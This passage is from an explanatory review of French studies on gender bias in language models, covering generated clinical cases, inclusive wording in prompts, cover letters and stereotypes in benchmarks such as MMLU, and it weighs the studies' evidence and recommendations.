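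The French models usually followed the prompt when it specified a gender. They wrote about a woman in 87.9% of cases from feminine prompts and about a man in 87.5% of cases from masculine ones. The Gender Shift was about 12% for both.

The rate of contradictions between the prompt's gender and the generated case was highest for breast cancer, at 23.8%, then ovarian cancer at 17% and prostate cancer at 16.7%. For breast cancer, the vast majority of contradictions came from masculine prompts. Since these were half the prompts, more than a third of the requests for a man with breast cancer must have produced a case that contradicted the requested gender.

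For heart attack, the Gender Shift was only 7.7%, so the study's title overstates its results. The models rarely wrote about a woman with a heart attack when the prompt didn't specify a gender, but they usually did when asked to. Even if every contradiction had come from a feminine prompt, about 85% of those prompts would still have worked.

Ducel and colleagues argue that contradicting a patient's stated gender does harm even when the generated gender matches that of the usual patient. Turning a man with breast cancer into a woman suggests that men don't get the disease, and real men with breast cancer already face stigma and late diagnosis. Transgender women can have prostate cancer, and a model that rewrites such a patient as a man misgenders her. The detector can count these errors because it doesn't infer gender from organs. The study covers only men and women, the two genders mentioned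 in the medical collections.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 had almost the same Gender Shift, 10.4% and 10.5%. This surprised the researchers and differs from MascuLead, where instruction-tuned versions mostly scored worse. One likely reason is that the team had fine-tuned both versions on the same instructions and cases, so the base model had also learned to follow this kind of request before the test.

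### Text quality and deaths

Ducel and colleagues also checked whether the models wrote worse cases about women. Cases about men and women were equally repetitive. Cases about men included 68.1% of the clinical elements requested in the prompt, compared with 63.5% for cases about women, but the researchers found no significant link with gender. They suggest the type of disorder may explain the difference, because the cases on breast and ovarian cancer, which were mostly about women, included the fewest requested elements.

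A keyword search suggested that the patient died in 44.2% of the cases about women and 36.7% of those about men. The researchers write that this difference does not seem significant, but they don't name the test they used. With roughly 9,000 cases about women and 11,000 about men, the difference would be highly significant if every case were independent. But the cases are not independent if many share a profile, and women appear more often in the cancer cases, which may explain some of the difference. It is therefore unclear whether the models are more likely to write that the patient dies when she is a woman.

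No doctor checked the texts. The researchers labelled 350 cases by hand and found the language sound and most of the content plausible to a lay reader, with exceptions such as a "virgin" who had just given birth. They argue that a link between a disorder and a gender matters even in a medically flawed text. This is reasonable for a study of bias, but a doctor would need to check the texts before anyone used them for teaching.

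### What should an unbiased model write?

Ducel and colleagues consider two standards for an unbiased model and reject both.

A model could write as many cases about women as about men, but for some disorders this would ignore biology. Nearly everyone with prostate cancer is a man, so a collection of prostate cancer cases in which half the patients were women would be of little use for most purposes.

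The model could instead match the real proportions of men and women with each disease, but the researchers object that these figures are themselves biased. Doctors sometimes mistake women's heart disease for anxiety and overlook depression and osteoporosis in men, so the statistics may undercount such patients. It is often unclear whether the figures record gender or sex assigned at birth, and therefore how they count transgender people. Social conditions also affect who falls ill. For example, poverty and violence increase the risk of depression, and women are more exposed to both.

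Underdiagnosis makes the recorded figures wrong, but correcting them would not account for the models' skew. If doctors miss heart attacks in women, the real share of women is above 40% and the models are even further from it. Correcting for missed depression in men would bring the figures closer to the models' ratio, but they would match only if there were about three and a half times as many depressed men as recorded.

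A figure can be accurate even when its causes are social. A woman whose depression results from poverty is still a patient, and future doctors should expect to meet her. The researchers made a similar argument against using employment statistics as a target for cover letters, but that argument is weaker in medicine because a patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis, whereas an applicant's gender should not affect hiring.

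The best standard may also depend on the purpose. Students learning how common a disease is need realistic proportions, but a course that teaches them not to overlook heart attacks in women could reasonably include a higher proportion of women than is found among hospital patients.

### Putting the patient's gender in the prompt

Ducel and colleagues recommend stating the patient's demographic details in every prompt, so that whoever builds a collection of cases decides how many men and women it contains. In their experiment, half the gendered prompts asked for men and half for women. For seven of the ten disorders, the larger group in the generated cases was at most 1.3 times the size of the smaller one. The ratio was 1.5 for prostate cancer, 1.7 for ovarian cancer and 2 for breast cancer.

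This remedy is easy and practical, but it only sets the patient's gender in the prompt and does not make the model less biased. It doesn't help when a user forgets to specify a gender. It also fails in about one case in eight, although the detector could find most of these failures and the user could regenerate those cases. Somebody still has to choose the proportions, and there is no agreed standard. The same problem arises for every other characteristic the prompt leaves open, such as skin colour or social class, some of which the researchers plan to study.

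They also call for close supervision by medical experts wherever language models are used in medical practice, including teaching. They worry that biased cases could strengthen future doctors' stereotypes and that biased models could contribute to wrong diagnoses. Their experiment doesn't test either concern, since it measures only who appears in the texts.

Krieger and colleagues did test diagnosis. They took the notes of 50 real heart and vascular patients, changed only the gender, and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times for each version. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower for the female version in eight cases and for the male version in three, and its rank did not differ significantly in the other 39. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman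 and 6.2 for the man. In four cases, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman.

Most of the differences were small. For one type of heart attack, the average ranks were 10.9 and 10.5 on a list of ten, so the model usually missed the diagnosis for both. Krieger and colleagues caution that they did not measure delays in treatment and that the clinical importance of the differences is unknown.

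## What do the authors propose, and does it work?

Stating a patient's gender in the prompt works when the user has a particular gender in mind. But someone who asks a chatbot for famous authors may want authors of any gender, and French has no neutral plural for "authors". By convention, the user would write the masculine plural "auteurs", a usage linguists call a masculine generic. Inclusive writing replaces it with forms that name more than one gender, such as the doublet "autrices et auteurs" or the contraction "auteur·rices".

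In *L'écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue*, Ducel, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested whether inclusive forms in a prompt change who a model writes about. Névéol and Fort worked on the study with Sayaka Sato, Lucie Escasain and Pascal Gygax, psycholinguists at the University of Fribourg.

### How people read the masculine

Supporters and opponents of inclusive writing disagree about whether readers of "auteurs" think of women as well as men. Ducel and colleagues trace this use of the masculine to seventeenth-century French grammarians, and quote a later grammarian, Nicolas Beauzée, who justified it in 1767 by claiming that males were superior to females. That history doesn't show how people read the form today, so psychologists have tested how readers interpret it.

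In *The masculine bias in fully gendered languages and ways to avoid it*, Kim, Angst and colleagues (2022) asked 121 Swiss students whether a person with a given first name could belong to a given group. When the group was named in the masculine plural, such as "ingénieurs" (engineers), the answers showed a strong bias towards men. Neutral wordings such as "les spécialistes en ingénierie" avoided this bias. The results were the same with French speakers in Québec.

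Kim and colleagues attribute the bias to frequency. A masculine plural can refer to a group of men or to a mixed group, so the group it refers to nearly always includes men. Readers come to associate the form with men automatically, even when the writer means everyone. Language models learn from text written under the same convention, so they could pick up the same association.

Inclusive forms do not always make readers' estimates more accurate. In *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) had participants read about a professional gathering and estimate how many men and women were there. Two inclusive forms raised the estimated share of women. Compared with what people believe about the gender balance of the real professions, this removed a bias towards men for neutral professions and reduced it for those stereotyped as female, but created a bias towards women for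 those stereotyped as male.

### Five famous authors

Ducel and colleagues adapted an older experiment in which people named celebrities. They prompted language models for five names, as in "Citer 5 noms d'auteurs :" (name five authors), using one of three verbs in each prompt. The prompts covered 49 roles, such as author and singer, each in six grammatical forms. Earlier studies had scored how strongly people associate these roles with men or women.

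They tested five instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four of the models are also on MascuLead. They ran each prompt ten times per model, which produced 44,100 texts. In one, Mistral lists J.K. Rowling, Stephen King, George R.R. Martin, Neil Gaiman and J.R.R. Tolkien in response to a request for "auteurs".

A program found the names and looked up each person's gender in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The team grouped all genders other than man and woman as non-binary. To check the program, one researcher labelled 1,350 texts by hand. Name detection reached an F1 score of 95%, with no significant difference in errors between men and women. The program identified the correct gender in 96% of cases.

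The table gives the percentage of men among the people named.

| Form in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | CroissantLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine ("auteurs") | 85 | 90 | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Doublet, masculine first ("auteurs et autrices") | 67 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 69 |
| Doublet, feminine first ("autrices et auteurs") | 60 | 63 | 49 | 59 | 51 |
| Contraction ("auteur·rices") | 63 | 58 | 68 | 19 | 79 |
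| Contraction with x ("auteur·rice·x·s") | 68 | 71 | 74 | 33 | 81 |
| Feminine ("autrices") | 13 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 11 |

Ducel and colleagues conclude that the models do not interpret the masculine as generic. When prompts used a masculine form such as "auteurs", on average 86% of the people the models named were men, and when they used a feminine form such as "autrices", about 80% were women.

Many fields have more famous men than famous women, which makes it hard to say what the right percentage would be. The imbalance can't explain the differences between forms, though, because every form covered the same 49 roles.

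The experiment also can't show how many women a neutral request would produce. "Autrices et auteurs" mentions women explicitly, so a model may take it as a request for some of each. The difference of about 30 percentage points between this doublet and the masculine therefore combines the bias of the masculine form with the effect of mentioning women. A noun with the same form for both genders, such as "artistes", would have helped separate the two, but the team left such nouns out because it needed words that change with gender. Kim and colleagues did include neutral wordings in their experiment on people.

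The most useful practical result is that putting the feminine form first in a doublet lowered the share of men in all five models' output, by 12 points on average, although both orders mean the same thing. The effect was strongest for roles stereotyped as masculine, and much larger than in experiments on people.

### Contractions

Contractions had much less consistent effects. In CroissantLLM, "auteur·rices" reduced the share of men only from 85% to 79%. In Mistral, it raised the share of women to 81%, the same as for the purely feminine form. Mistral seems to treat the contraction as a feminine form, so the user gets a list of mostly women instead of mostly men. The average over the five models, 57% men, looks balanced, but it would be 67% without Mistral.

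Ducel and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. CroissantLLM's tokeniser splits "auteur·rices" into "auteur", "·" and "rices", which leaves the masculine noun whole. Mistral's also splits "auteur" into "aut" and "eur". The intact masculine noun might therefore bias CroissantLLM towards men. The team has not tested this and asks for further analysis, which could start by comparing, within a single model, nouns that the tokeniser keeps whole with nouns that it splits.

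Non-binary people made up less than 1% of those named. Some French speakers use the contraction with an x to show that they are non-binary, but using it did not significantly increase the number of non-binary celebrities the models named. All five models also named more men with it than with the ordinary contraction.

The percentages leave out 20% of the names, which were missing, unreadable or impossible to link to a gender. Many models did not give five names, or gave names that did not belong to anyone famous. Feminine prompts and contractions with an x produced the fewest celebrities, so the x form also lowers quality. The researchers point out that Wikipedia has a disproportionate number of biographies of men. If Wikidata does too, the program was more likely to miss a woman's gender than a man's, and the table understates the share of women.

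### Is it a "win-win"?

Ducel and colleagues call inclusive prompts a simple, cheap and effective "win-win" strategy that reduces gender bias both in generated text and in people. They present their experiment as the first on how inclusive writing affects generated French text, but their 2024 cover-letter study had already included inclusive prompts, with less encouraging results.

In that study, Ducel and colleagues replaced "diplômé" in "Je suis diplômé" (I hold a degree) with "diplômé(e)" or "diplômé·e". The last row gives the results for neutral prompts such as "Je possède un diplôme". The Gender Gap is calculated from the published percentages.

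| Prompt | Masculine letters | Feminine letters | Neutral letters | Gender Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "diplômé" | 60.2% | 7.9% | 29.8% | 52.3 |
| "diplômé(e)" | 33.4% | 10.5% | 51.1% | 22.9 |
| "diplômé·e" | 36.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% | 22.1 |
| No gender | 42.1% | 20.1% | 35% | 22.0 |

With inclusive writing, the gap was less than half as large as with the masculine prompt, but about the same as with a prompt that gave no gender. Among letters labelled masculine or feminine, the masculine share was 88% for "diplômé", 76% for "diplômé(e)", 71% for "diplômé·e" and 68% for neutral prompts. By that measure, avoiding gender worked slightly better than inclusive writing.

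The two studies are consistent with each other. The 2026 study compares inclusive prompts with masculine ones, and the letters improved in that comparison too. Neither study shows that inclusive wording works better than neutral wording.

The letters are an imperfect test of the 2026 claim. They came from six older models, five of them base models, and none was used in the celebrity experiment. A list of celebrities can include both men and women, but a letter has one writer, so a model that starts from "diplômé·e" has to keep using such contractions, avoid gendered words or choose a gender. The detector has no label for inclusive forms, so the table doesn't show how often the models kept them. The neutral prompts also used four templates, while the others used only one.

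The evidence suggests that a user who would otherwise write "auteurs" will probably get more women in the output by writing "autrices et auteurs". A contraction is riskier because its effect depends on the model. For a text about one person, leaving gender out of the prompt is at least as good, although even then the models wrote about twice as many masculine letters as feminine ones.

### The wording of the answers

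The claimed benefit for people is less certain. Experiments on readers show that inclusive text changes what people imagine, but the main reader of a prompt is the user who wrote it. Other people would see inclusive wording only if the model's answers contained it. Ducel and colleagues counted the celebrities in the answers but did not study their wording.

In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) report that models rarely use inclusive wording on their own. They took everyday French instructions, removed those that referred to particular men, and gave the rest to six commercial and open models. They then searched the answers for masculine generics, such as "un athlète" in a sentence about how athletes should train. About 28% of answers contained a masculine generic when the instruction had none, compared with 79% when it had one.

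This could mean that models imitate the user's wording, which would be good news for people who write inclusively. But part of the difference probably comes from the topic, because an instruction with a masculine generic is always about people, while one without may be about cooking or software and not require mentioning anyone. Measuring imitation alone would require giving a model the same instruction in masculine, neutral and inclusive wording.

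Asking a model directly for neutral language may work better than hoping it will imitate such language. Doyen and Todirascu cite a German study by Schmidt and Hess (2026), in which a strict standing instruction to write neutrally led to substantially more neutral and mixed forms. A developer could set such an instruction for everyone, so users who have never heard of inclusive writing would benefit too.

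Ducel and colleagues also suggest that developers could use tools like INCLURE, published in 2024, to turn masculine generics in a model's French answers into inclusive forms before users see them. Developers could also train models further on inclusive text. The team has not tested either idea. It also expects inclusive prompts to work in other languages with grammatical gender, including German, Spanish and Russian, but tested only French.

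### Beyond gender and beyond prompts

The researchers' proposals go beyond wording. In *Desiderata for Actionable Bias Research*, a position paper for a workshop in Amsterdam, Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) asked their field to make bias evaluations more visible, study biases other than gender, and involve language model developers in reducing bias.

MascuLead was an attempt to gain visibility. Its ranking for neutral prompts had no new models after a year, so there is little sign so far that developers have adopted it.

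The team also studies other biases. *Code-Switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs* (Ducel, Névéol and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models treat code-switching, the mixing of two languages common among bilingual people, as a sign of a user's ethnicity and respond with hidden racist or xenophobic bias. The gender detector relies on French endings, which don't mark ethnicity, so the researchers put the clue in the prompt instead and compare the texts that models generate.

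Ducel, Clémentine Bleuze, Névéol, the linguist Emily M. Bender and Fort also wrote *The Umbrella Coup: Alignment, LLMs, and the Misdirection of Ethics Discourse in NLP*. Ducel's CV lists it as submitted to the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. It does not appear to be public yet.

### Stereotypes in benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, may contribute to bias. In *Les benchmarks sont une source de biais des LLM*, Ducel, Digoin-Caparros and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark rewards models for whatever its questions treat as knowledge, and that developers also use benchmarks as training data.

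They read more than 15,000 English questions from three popular benchmarks and marked the ones containing stereotypes. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. CommonSenseQA is meant to test common sense, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems.

In MMLU they found stereotypes in 207 of 14,028 questions, or 1.5%. Gender was the most frequent category, with 85 cases. In CommonSenseQA they marked 105 of 1,140 questions, or 9.2%, but 38 of these simply require knowledge of the United States and 15 are politically slanted. In MGSM they found one case among 250 problems, a question about a race whose 240 Asian runners are all either Japanese or Chinese.

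More than half of the stereotypes in MMLU are in quotations. One question quotes Ban Zhao, a Chinese writer of the first century, on the duties of a wife, and asks which expectations of women the passage describes. Answering correctly doesn't require accepting those views, and a history test needs such sources. Excluding the quotations, 100 questions contain stereotypes, or 0.7% of the total.

The imbalance in who appears is larger. Men make up over 90% of the people quoted in MMLU, and only 8.8% of those whose nationality is known come from outside the West. Masculine words account for 63% of gendered words in MMLU and 77% in CommonSenseQA. In MGSM the figure is only 52%, but women in its problems often teach, babysit or cook.

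Some errors could also do harm. One MMLU question asks how many centimetres long an embryo is 28 days after conception and offers only whole numbers from 1 to 4, though the real length is about 4 millimetres. The researchers worry that this error could contribute to misinformation about abortion. They also found factual errors in 8 of the 21 questions on HIV.

Kraft and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* that biased benchmarks encourage developers to build models that rely on biased assumptions. According to Ducel and colleagues, Kraft's team found gender, religious and geographic biases in 20 benchmarks.

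The audit shows that the questions are biased, but not that they make models biased, which is what the title claims. To test that, researchers would have to train or select models with the original questions and with corrected ones, then compare the models' bias. The team has published corrected versions of all three benchmarks, so others could run this test. MMLU has so few stereotyped questions that removing them could well have little effect.

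### More caution in using models

Ducel and colleagues recommend tests designed for a particular task, quality checks before publication, and a bias test alongside every general benchmark. They also discuss proposals to involve the people a system affects and to measure its effects in real use, for example in clinical trials.

Finally, Ducel and colleagues recommend that people be more careful about using and deploying general-purpose models, especially on a large scale and in sensitive settings. They recommend this because researchers do not know how to evaluate such models properly, and perhaps cannot. A general-purpose model has no defined task, so nobody can foresee all its uses or test them in advance.

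This argument requires only that biased models can score well on benchmarks, whether or not benchmarks cause bias. On MascuLead, three of the models with the best benchmark scores were among the most biased. People are biased too, including some of the students in Ngo and colleagues' study, so avoiding a model does not guarantee a fairer result. The choice in each setting should depend on how the model compares with what people do there now. A popular model still calls for caution, because it can repeat the same bias in far more letters or clinical cases than any one person could write.
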